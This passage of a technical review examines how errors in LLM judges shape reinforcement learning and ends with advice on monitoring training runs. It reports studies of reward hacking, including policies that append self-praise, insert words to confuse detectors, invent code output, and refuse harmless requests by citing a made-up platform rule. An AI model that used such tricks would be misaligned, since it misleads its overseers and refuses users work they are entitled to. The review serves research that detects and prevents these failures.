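The optimizer may also matter. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences between fractional rewards, just as it does with scores from 0 to 100, and a difference of one YES could easily be a judge's mistake. Chang and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model to search the web with a judge that gave partial credit. Over the course of training, the model scored between 55.8% and 64.8% on held-out questions without the division, and between 49.7% and 58.7% with it. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses GRPO, while Zhang and colleagues used Reinforce++, which scales advantages over the whole batch. This might be why the fractional reward did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested this by changing only the optimizer.

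Many of the one-point differences are probably due to chance. In the large ones, the fractional reward left the model below its starting score. This happened to Llama-3.2-3B on IFEval and, by a wide margin if that figure is right, to Llama 4 Maverick on single-turn instructions. In these three papers, the all-or-nothing reward never left a model more than 0.4 points below its starting score.

This makes the all-or-nothing reward the safer default when most groups contain at least one rollout that passes every check. A designer can test for this before training by sampling a few hundred groups from the policy and running the checks on them. The same sample shows how often the policy passes each check, and whether one is far harder than the rest.

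If most groups have no fully successful rollout, it makes sense to first shorten the instructions or sample more rollouts. Replaying failures is another option when the judge has few false positives. Otherwise, a fractional or mixed reward can get training started, preferably without dividing by the standard deviation.

For an instruction with both hard and soft constraints, the reward could be the product of the code checks multiplied by the average of the judge's verdicts. A radiator note that is too long would earn nothing, while one that the judge wrongly failed on tone would lose only part of the reward. The code checks can have this larger effect because they are more reliable than the judge's verdicts. None of these experiments tested this combination.

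## What wrong verdicts teach the model

A judge's mistakes are often systematic. It may reject nearly every note that contains a joke, or misread a criterion in the same way for every response to a prompt. Sensitivity and specificity completely describe only random mistakes, which the calculations so far have mostly assumed. Because GRPO compares the rollouts within a group, what the policy learns from a mistake depends on which rollouts share it.

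### One wrong NO among eight

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the radiator prompt, and four of them address the reader throughout. The table shows each rollout's advantage under different verdicts.

| Verdicts | Compliant, gets YES | Compliant, gets NO | Fails, gets YES | Fails, gets NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.00 | none | none | −1.00 |
| One false negative | +1.29 | −0.77 | none | −0.77 |
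| One false positive | +0.77 | none | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| NO for all eight | none | 0 | none | 0 |

With one false negative, three of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The wrongly rejected rollout gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or −0.77, the same as the four real failures. The other three compliant rollouts get +1.29, more than they would get with correct verdicts. The four compliant rollouts still average +0.77, so this group still favors compliance, but less strongly.

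If every rollout in a group gets the same wrong verdict on a criterion, that verdict, like any unanimous one, wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything false. A fractional reward still lets the other criteria distinguish the rollouts, but if the reward is all-or-nothing, a constant NO on one criterion gives every rollout the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Random errors affect different features in different groups. The wrongly rejected note may open with a greeting in one group and contain a long sentence in the next. Over many groups, the pushes against these features roughly cancel. The policy still learns to comply, but more slowly, because the errors shrink the reward gap and with it the average push toward compliance.

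Now suppose the judge makes the same number of mistakes but always rejects notes that use commands like "Turn the valve slowly", because the word "you" is missing. The note with commands gets −0.77 in every such group, and the notes that say "you should turn the valve slowly" get +1.29. These effects add up, so the policy will probably stop writing commands, although they address the reader and are the natural way to give instructions.

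### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random errors hurt training by adding them on purpose. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. For each group of rollouts, they reversed all the test results with a fixed probability. They scored the policy on 90 other problems using the correct test results.

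Without added errors, the policy scored 0.890. It lost less than one point at error rates up to 20%, about two points at 30%, and much more at 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than measured.

Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage, so if it happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is still 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of the correct one. A group in which every rollout deserves the same reward still gets identical rewards after the reversal, so it has no effect on training.

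A judge that errs on one rollout at a time does more damage. If all eight rollouts comply and the judge wrongly rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, when the correct update is zero. With a false negative rate of 10%, this happens in more than half of all fully compliant groups. These spurious updates cancel out in the long run, but they add noise once the policy has become good.

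The experiment is consistent with this. Without errors, the final score was 0.884. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.883 when the errors reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed single rollouts and 0.852 when they reversed single test results. The last two kinds of error had only two runs each.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of wrong rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning. Slower learning often means a worse final model, because a run with a fixed number of steps can end before the policy has caught up. Policies also vary widely in how much error they tolerate. In one study from the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

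The direction of the errors also matters somewhat. In another study, on programming, two sets of random errors had the same reward gap of 0.3, but the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. It scored 20.8 with correct rewards.

### Errors that follow a feature

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on the response. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because an exact checker can measure the policy's true accuracy at every step. With that checker as the reward, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

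In one run, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark for equations. The policy stopped using the mark and then reached about the same accuracy as before. In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

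Egashira and colleagues count both results only as delays, because the answers to the sums ended up right. For a criterion about style, the same result would be a failure, because the reward is supposed to improve how the response is written.

The checker's false negative rate fell quickly in these runs, although the checker never changed, because the policy stopped writing the good answers that the checker rejected. A designer who measures the judge's errors again partway through training could easily mistake a drop like this for an improvement in the judge. It helps to keep a fixed set of good responses from before training and run the judge on those as well.

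False positives triggered by a specific feature of the response can do more lasting harm. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when trained with the exact checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy learned to write code and then make up the output.

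Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the feature appears before training and the average advantage that responses with the feature would get from correct verdicts. Rewarding a common feature ruins the policy if the feature mostly accompanies wrong answers. If it mostly accompanies right ones, the policy improves for a while and then stops, because nearly every rollout earns a YES. A rare feature that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear before the policy can learn it.

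Shang and colleagues reach a related conclusion from theory. An error has little effect if it concerns a response that the policy almost never writes. A reward that is wrongly low also usually does little harm, unless the response is one of the best. By this reasoning, the false NO for commands in the radiator note is harmful, because the policy often writes such notes and they are as good as any other response.

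The overall error rate doesn't reflect these differences. In another run, the checker accepted answers close to the correct number on either side. Egashira and colleagues then halved that range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only above the correct number, or only below it. This produced fewer false positives at the start of training but a worse policy at the end, apparently because the errors now pushed consistently in one direction.

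### Cheap judges with natural errors

Experiments that add errors deliberately show what wrong verdicts can do to a model, but not how often real judges cause those effects. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied judges' own errors without adding any. They screened 52 models, trained policies with 12 of them as judges, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from that of a frontier model. The frontier models they used as references, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, agreed with each other on 84% to 91% of verdicts, so some of the verdicts counted as errors are only differences of opinion.

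The tasks were medical questions from HealthBench and legal and financial questions from PRBench. A response had to meet 11 to 18 weighted criteria on average, and the reward was based on the weighted sum of the judge's verdicts. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, though only the largest was trained on the legal and financial questions.

The table shows some of the results on the harder HealthBench questions. Agreement is measured against the three references, which also scored the trained policies. The reward gap is estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

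| Judge during training | Agreement | Reward gap | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
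| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The 8B policy improved with almost every judge, including Qwen3 Next 80B, which disagreed with the references on 35% of verdicts. It did as well with that judge as with GPT-OSS-20B, which disagreed on only 19%. Averaged across all three subjects, Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best judge, and its verdicts cost about 1% as much as the references'.

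This robustness has limits. LFM2 24B's verdicts were barely better than guessing. The 8B policy still improved slightly when trained on them, but the two smaller policies ended below their starting scores. The smallest policy's responses shrank from about 800 tokens to a single token.

Qwen3 8B's agreement was close to that of Gemma 4 26B, yet all three policies trained on its verdicts performed far worse after training than before. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues couldn't determine why. Its errors may follow a pattern that the agreement figure doesn't show, or the runs may have had a technical problem.

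How useful agreement seems depends largely on whether the Qwen3 8B judge is included. Without it, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge. In the results for the 8B policy alone, with that judge included, no measure of agreement accounted for more than 10%.

The researchers ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between judges could be chance. They also didn't test for biases that a policy could learn. The reward averages over a dozen or more criteria, which dilutes each wrong verdict, so the results may not carry over to a reward based on a single YES or NO.

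### Twelve verdicts out of 750

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes 814 training runs that tested which of a judge's errors affect a policy's answers to new questions. In a purely factual task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered short trivia questions from memory or wrote "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the policy was right more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the policy on about 750 others.

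The main judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each gave a probability that an answer was correct. With a YES threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the policy learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

At the strictest setting, the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted an answer from Llama only if it gave that answer a probability above 0.98. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so this correct answer received no reward. The judge was similarly unsure about the capitals of other former states. Llama answered twelve training questions of this kind correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

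After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of 187 questions about the capitals of former states. It had known these capitals before training, and none of them were in the training set. It no longer named a capital for Yugoslavia or South Vietnam. It still answered 99% of questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

A judge that rejects every answer could still change the policy because the policy can abstain. Suppose six of eight rollouts answer "Rome" and two say "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", that answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and abstaining gets −1.73. If the judge rejects it, "Rome" gets −0.58 and abstaining gets +1.73. Without the option to abstain, all eight rollouts would answer "Rome" and get a NO, and the policy would stay the same. Llama originally answered "Rome" every time, so it presumably began abstaining on other questions first.

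To check that the twelve verdicts were responsible, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only those twelve. With one list, which accepted as many answers overall as an exact answer key would, Llama refused an average of 5% of the former-state capitals when all twelve training answers got a YES and 90% when all twelve got a NO. Each average covers three runs, and the results of the two sets of runs didn't overlap.

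A stricter list gave similar results for both policies. The figures are the percentages of known former-state capitals that the policy refused, from two runs each.

| Of the twelve training answers, the list rejected | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 15 |
| Four | 85 | 41 |
| Eight | 91 | 81 |
| All twelve | 97 | 76 |

The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. One judge, OLMo-2-13B, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained on its verdicts refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

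When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it still had most of that knowledge.

The usual measurements, accuracy and abstention rate, looked normal despite the loss, because the judges had only changed which questions the policy refused. For comparison, the researchers trained policies with the answer key plus random rejections. At the same abstention rate, those policies withheld 26.6 known answers per 100 new questions, and the policies trained with judges withheld 25.5.

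Using several judges didn't help either. At the same strict setting, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. Policies trained on these verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals. The judges largely made the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

The damage extended beyond former states. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", policies trained with strict judges refused to give 83% of the answers that Llama had been sure of. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

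### Which errors spread

In this study, when a judge gave a wrong answer a YES, the policy usually memorized that answer for that question but rarely made similar mistakes on others. The table shows how much of an error's effect on the training questions also appeared on new ones.

| Error in the verdicts | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| YES for wrong answers picked by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
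| YES for wrong answers that only one judge accepts | 9% |
| NO for the correct answers that a particular judge rejects | 26% |
| YES for long wrong answers | 67% |
| NO for most correct answers to certain types of question | 77% to 87% |

An error spreads if it is fairly consistent and depends on something the policy can recognize in a new question or in its own answer. Rejecting 80% of the correct answers to one type of question raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 percentage points, but rejecting 50% raised them by only 10 points.

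Raising the threshold for a YES produces fewer false positives, but it makes false negatives more likely to fall on a whole kind of question. With the default threshold, 72% of the variation in verdicts was between questions and the rest was between different answers to the same question. At the strictest threshold, 87% was between questions.

The researchers also tried training without the judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common one if it appeared at least 20 times. This worked almost as well as an answer key, and the model lost only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. The method can't replace a judge of tone, though, because 32 sampled letters of condolence would all differ, leaving no most common one to reward.

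### Could the same happen with tone?

The policy in this study answered trivia questions, which have right or wrong answers, and it could always earn half the reward by saying "I don't know". A policy that has to write a warm letter has no such option. If the judge rejects every letter in a group, the policy doesn't change.

A similar loss could occur with tone only under three conditions. The judge would have to reject one recognizable kind of good letter, such as warm letters that contain a joke, much more often than other good letters. The policy would have to write letters both with and without jokes for the same prompt, so that one kind could get a higher reward than the other. The judge would also have to make this mistake on many prompts, or the policy would have no general pattern to learn.

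All of this seems plausible. A policy can leave out a joke more easily than it can learn to answer in Chinese, and readers who disagree about tone probably disagree more about some kinds of letters than others. A very strict judge could also train the policy to exaggerate. If it rejects seven restrained letters and accepts one effusive one, the effusive letter gets an advantage of +2.65, even if all eight are warm enough for most readers.

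The most direct evidence concerns length. When the researchers deliberately gave a YES to long wrong answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. OLMo-2-13B, one of the real judges, had a similar effect on Llama, whose answers on one dataset became about twice as long. About a third of the answers Llama used to get wrong there came out right, so a learned form isn't always harmful.

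In the experiments with cheap judges, average responses to the legal and financial questions also grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost 5,000, the maximum allowed, with every judge. Some of the added text may have been useful, but the researchers couldn't separate this from a bias toward long answers. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which policies learned to exploit six of eight biases planted in judges applying written criteria.

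One attempt to move beyond trivia was inconclusive. *Blind Spots* collected responses to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and checked whether two judges wrongly rejected harmless answers more often in some categories than in others. No category stood out, so the researchers didn't train a policy. Judges' errors evidently don't always cluster in the categories a researcher thinks to check.

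None of these experiments deliberately added false NOs for a tone constraint, though a test would be fairly simple. A researcher could train two policies on the same friendly notes, changing only the verdicts on notes with a joke, and then count the jokes in the notes each policy writes for new prompts. Until somebody tries this, claims about tone rest on evidence about length, format and language, which are easier to recognize than warmth.

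### The amount of error and its pattern

The results from the experiments with cheap judges and those with former-state capitals seem at first to conflict on how much wrong verdicts matter. In the cheap-judge experiments, a judge that was wrong about twice as often as another trained an equally good 8B policy. In the capitals experiments, changing the verdicts on 12 of 750 questions (1.6%) raised refusals in one category by 85 percentage points.

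The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues compared average scores over many questions and criteria, and an average can hide the loss of a small category. Their reference judges might also make the same errors as the judge used in training, in which case their scores wouldn't reveal the loss. We therefore don't know whether the policies trained with cheap judges had a similar loss.

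However, the blind spots appeared mainly when the judges were made stricter. With the default threshold, policies refused at most 12% of the former-state capitals, and usually none. The cheap judges ran with ordinary prompts and the default threshold, which may be one reason they worked so well. The safe range is narrow, though. When the judges were strict enough to accept only as many answers as the answer key, two of the four already led Llama to refuse about 40% of the category, though individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

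Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. That seems right, but 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The rate also matters a great deal at the extremes, as LFM2 24B shows. For a judge with a reasonable reward gap, though, finding out what its errors have in common is probably more useful than making it a few points more accurate.

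Finding a kind of good response that the judge often rejects takes fewer labels than measuring its overall error rates precisely. People can collect a dozen clearly good responses of each kind that matters, such as notes with jokes, notes made up of commands, very short notes and notes to an angry tenant. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good responses in general but 80% of one kind. The chance that it rejects at least six of the dozen is more than 99% for that kind and less than 0.1% for a kind it rejects at the general 10% rate.

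The weakness of this check is that somebody has to think of the kinds in advance. Reading good responses that the judge rejected can suggest more kinds. It makes sense to repeat the check whenever the threshold changes, and to run it on the combined verdict if several judges vote.

The share of YES verdicts won't show whether jokes have disappeared from the notes. To check for such changes after training, the designer can have the old and new policies answer the same fresh prompts and compare how often each kind of response appears.

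An occasional step with a better judge may limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker for one step in every ten, which was enough to keep accuracy rising in the runs that had leveled off. In the run that had collapsed, they needed it for every second step. In most cases the policy still kept the feature that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

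## How models earn a YES without meeting the criterion

A judge's specificity usually falls during training, even if the judge itself never changes. Training reinforces any response that earns a YES, including the few that the judge wrongly accepts. As the policy writes more of those, the judge makes the same mistake more often. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the responses don't get better at what the designer wanted.

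*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The policy can learn to trigger the bias, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that include praise of their own quality.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose 50% of a policy's radiator notes are friendly, 49% are unfriendly, and 1% are unfriendly but include the sentence "I've kept this note friendly." The judge gives a YES to 80% of the friendly notes, 20% of the unfriendly notes without that sentence, and all of the notes with it. In a simplified version of training, the policy writes each kind of note in proportion to the number of YES verdicts that kind received in the previous round.

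| Round | Friendly notes | Unfriendly notes with the sentence | YES rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 51% | 78% |
| 2 | 92% | 3% | 77% | 53% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 81% | 1% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 83% | 0% |
| 20 | 37% | 63% | 93% | 0% |
| 30 | 6% | 94% | 99% | 0% |

The policy improves at first. Then the notes get worse while the YES rate keeps rising, so someone watching only the reward would see steady progress. Specificity falls to zero because the policy stops writing the unfriendly notes that the judge could recognize.

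The sentence eventually prevails because it earns a YES more reliably than friendliness does. False negatives, where the judge rejects a friendly note, help tricks like this spread. In this model, if the judge accepted every friendly note, the sentence would never appear in more than 2% of notes.

A labeled sample can easily miss a rare trick. If the trick occurs in one response in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 responses will contain no example 90% of the time, but a training run with 100,000 rollouts will contain about ten. A response that uses the trick gets a large advantage whenever the rest of its group gets a NO.

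Egashira and colleagues saw the same effect in their arithmetic experiments. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, although its rule stayed the same.

Many judges lean toward YES even before training. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model they cite leaned heavily toward NO. Deliberate attacks can also make many judges accept worthless text, and larger judges aren't reliably more resistant.

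### Ordinary mistakes, repeated

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's new reward is undeserved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using YES/NO verdicts from either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn a YES, and counted a YES as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all answered NO.

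| Judge during training | Subject | Wrong YES, share of all verdicts before training | Wrong share of new YES verdicts during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

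Part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini may have occurred because the policy had fewer real improvements left to make, but the same should then have happened with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when the run ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong YES verdicts by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out. In the remaining 29%, the response covered the right topic but not the specific point. For example, a radiator note with the line "take care with the valve" might get a YES for warning about hot water.

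GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies apparently produced more of the responses that judges ordinarily get wrong, rather than discovering anything unusual. This is hard to notice because each response looks normal.

### Responses that praise themselves

Other hacks are obvious to anyone who reads the responses. Early in their work on AdvancedIF, He and colleagues found that their policy had begun adding remarks like "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The judge sometimes treated such a remark as evidence and answered YES.

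In one published example, the user wanted up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. After each joke, the policy explained in parentheses which requirements the joke met. It then revised one joke, repeated the whole set and started to repeat it again before the text broke off.

He and colleagues added two criteria to every prompt. The response must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and complete, so that the last sentence isn't cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples instead of a count.

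In another example, training the judge on expert verdicts also seemed to help. The prompt asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the untuned judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points and rewrote the text several times. The policy trained with the tuned judge wrote a single invitation, but it contained ten exclamation points. Removing the self-praise made the response cleaner but not compliant. A simple code check would have caught the error.

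*Gaia2* (2026) describes a similar repair for an agent that uses software tools. During training, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. A general check on style stopped this. In both cases, somebody had to notice the trick before writing the criterion that stopped it.

### What a fast-rising reward means

Peng and colleagues found that the reward rose faster with a judge alone than with code alone. They think this may be because a judge is "easier to fit or hack".

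The reward curves don't settle the question, because the two rewards measured different things and hard constraints may be more difficult to meet. The policy trained with a judge for every constraint also improved a great deal on IFEval, which means much of its progress was real.

A high reward that hardly grows during training can also be a bad sign. Peng and colleagues trained a judge from a 7B model and compared it with the untuned model. The untuned judge gave higher rewards at the start, but those rewards grew little and the resulting policy was worse. A judge that already accepts most responses leaves little room for improvement.

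Zeng and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between reward and test scores. A policy trained only on soft constraints, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, earned more reward than one trained only on hard constraints but scored lower on IFEval (77.8% versus 80.8%). They conclude that the soft-constraint policy exploited the judge. IFEval tests hard constraints, which gave the policy trained on them an advantage, but they report the same pattern on CFBench.

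The judge may have been easy to exploit because it checked all the constraints in one call and often overlooked violations. On soft constraints, its score for agreement with experts was 74.5% in a single call and 83.5% when it checked each constraint separately.

### A model that judges itself

Dash and colleagues also tried using a single model as both policy and judge, which avoids running a second model. By step 400, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, although its measured reward had risen. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the model drifts toward answering YES for nearly every response and criterion.

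A model that judges its own responses tends to overlook the same mistakes it makes as a writer, so it can answer YES when the criterion isn't met. Because the same parameters do both jobs, training can also raise the reward by making the model more likely to answer YES, and nothing in the reward favors writing better responses instead.

Using a separate judge rules out the second way, since training doesn't change the judge. In the earlier run with a fixed copy of the initial model as the judge, the policy neither improved nor got worse. That run lasted only 200 steps, but it suggests that most of the damage came from changing the judge along with the policy.

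To stabilize the process, Dash and colleagues had the model judge each criterion three or eight times instead of once, which reduced random errors. They also trained it as a judge on examples with known answers and on its own recent responses. A recent response became a positive example if at least 75% of the votes were YES and a negative one if at most 37.5% were. They didn't use the responses in between.

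They also added a penalty that makes a YES less likely when a response has failed at least one criterion. This can also discourage correct YES verdicts, because a response that fails one criterion may meet the others. In line with this, a weaker penalty worked better than a strong one.

| Training | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Known examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
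| Known examples, three votes, weak penalty | 75.56% |
| Known and recent examples, three votes | 76.27% |
| Known and recent examples, eight votes | 77.02% |

The best version gained about three points, while the policy gained more than eight in 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge. The stabilized runs were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear whether they would have stayed stable. A separate judge seems much safer when one is available.

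### Reasoning judges and a misleading success

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before answering. They treated the 0-to-9 scores from GPT-OSS-120B, their "gold-standard" judge, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, either directly or after reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training several policies, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

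Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top score from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed this.

When the judges reasoned, the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, so the policies succeeded by the study's own measure. But the researchers found that one of them, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused harmless requests. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it replied that a platform rule forbade writing essays, made up the text of that rule, and added a note approving its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 answers they read.

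The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 gave this policy 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B to target the trick didn't help.

The high scores therefore show that the policy had learned what GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 reward, which in this case had little to do with good answers. The small judges may have transmitted a weakness of GPT-OSS-120B to the policy, because the scores rose only when the judges had trained on its written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without that reasoning produced the usual high rewards and low gold-standard scores.

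A judge's agreement with the gold standard before training didn't predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge that received a list of criteria but didn't reason scored 89.7, and a 4B judge that did reason scored 85.9. Policies trained with the 14B judge soon began to score lower with GPT-OSS-120B, while policies trained with the 4B judge did not.

These judges gave one score for the whole answer, which makes such a trick easier than a YES or NO on a single criterion does. A judge would have less basis for accepting a refusal if the question were "Does the response name a habit to change?" A word-count check in code would also reject most refusals. However, giving the non-reasoning judges a list of criteria wasn't enough to prevent the trick when they still returned only an overall score.

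### Traps for known shortcuts

Guo and colleagues looked for hacking directly, using the trap prompts described earlier. Their scripts detect copied placeholders, repeated words, lists filled with dummy entries, and section markers copied without any sections. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the response takes at least one of these shortcuts, and it never affects the reward. Having a judge check the response against the purpose of the instruction cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A 7B judge did almost as well as a 32B one.

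A penalty for moving far from the initial policy is a common safeguard, but it did not prevent reward hacking in these experiments or in those of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

The same method could work for some soft constraints. A friendly note rarely contains the word "friendly", so a script could count how often the word appears in answers to prompts that ask for a friendly tone. But traps only find shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

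### What strictness can and can't remove

A strict criterion helps when the judge detects a flaw but would otherwise still answer YES. It should prevent many wrong YES verdicts on responses that meet only part of the criterion, especially if the designer also splits compound criteria. The rule that missing information means NO should help when the judge tends to fill in what the response leaves out.

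Stricter grading doesn't help when the judge can't detect a flaw. Suppose the judge assigns a 97% probability of YES to unfriendly notes that include the sentence "I've kept this note friendly", and 85% to friendly notes. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would reject the friendly notes and still accept the unfriendly ones.

A stricter judge can make a trick spread faster. In the first example, notes with the sentence outnumber friendly notes after 18 rounds. If a stricter judge accepted only 60% of friendly notes but still accepted every note with the sentence, they would outnumber friendly notes after 8 rounds.

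Requiring a YES on every criterion also gives only limited protection against tricks that fool the judge. If a trick works half the time on each of six criteria independently, it earns an all-or-nothing reward only 1.6% of the time. But a sentence like "all instructions are followed" may fool the judge on either all six criteria or none, in which case it earns the reward 50% of the time.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the reward less predictable by dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that works on only a few criteria is rewarded less often. A version that drops similar criteria together scored even higher when a stronger judge graded it on new kinds of questions. The method probably does little against a sentence that gets a YES on every criterion.

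A judge can also be right about every criterion while the responses get worse in ways that no criterion covers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, strong judges given the criteria preferred the trained policy's responses, even when GPT-OSS-120B had supplied the reward, but strong judges without the criteria preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's responses covered more of the required points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The remedy is to add criteria for the missing qualities, since stricter verdicts on the existing criteria would push the policy further in the same direction.

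### Monitoring a training run

Someone has to check more than the reward during training. The intervals below are reasonable starting points, but only the interval for the second judge comes from a published experiment. In that experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts at each check.

| Signal | When to check | Warning sign | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES rate for each criterion | Every step | One rate jumps or approaches 100% | The policy has learned the criterion or found a trick |
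| Groups with equal rewards | Every step | More than half of all groups | The criterion is too easy, too hard or no longer separates responses |
| Response length | Every step | Steady growth or a sharp drop | Padding and self-praise, or avoiding whatever is hard to write |
| YES rate from a second judge | Every 25 steps | Flat or falling while the first judge's rate rises | The policy is exploiting the first judge |
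| People's checks of YES and NO verdicts | Every 100 steps and after any warning | More wrong verdicts than before | The judge is less reliable on the current responses |

The YES rate needs to be tracked separately for each criterion because an average can hide a sudden jump in one of them. A jump can come from hacking or from the policy quickly learning something simple, like numbering steps. Reading twenty responses of the kind that recently began to earn a YES will usually show which.

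Counting all-YES groups separately from all-NO groups also helps. If most groups are all YES and people agree with the verdicts, the policy has learned the criterion and the designer can drop the easy prompts. If people disagree, the judge is accepting nearly everything. When groups are all NO, the prompts may be too hard or the judge may be rejecting good responses.

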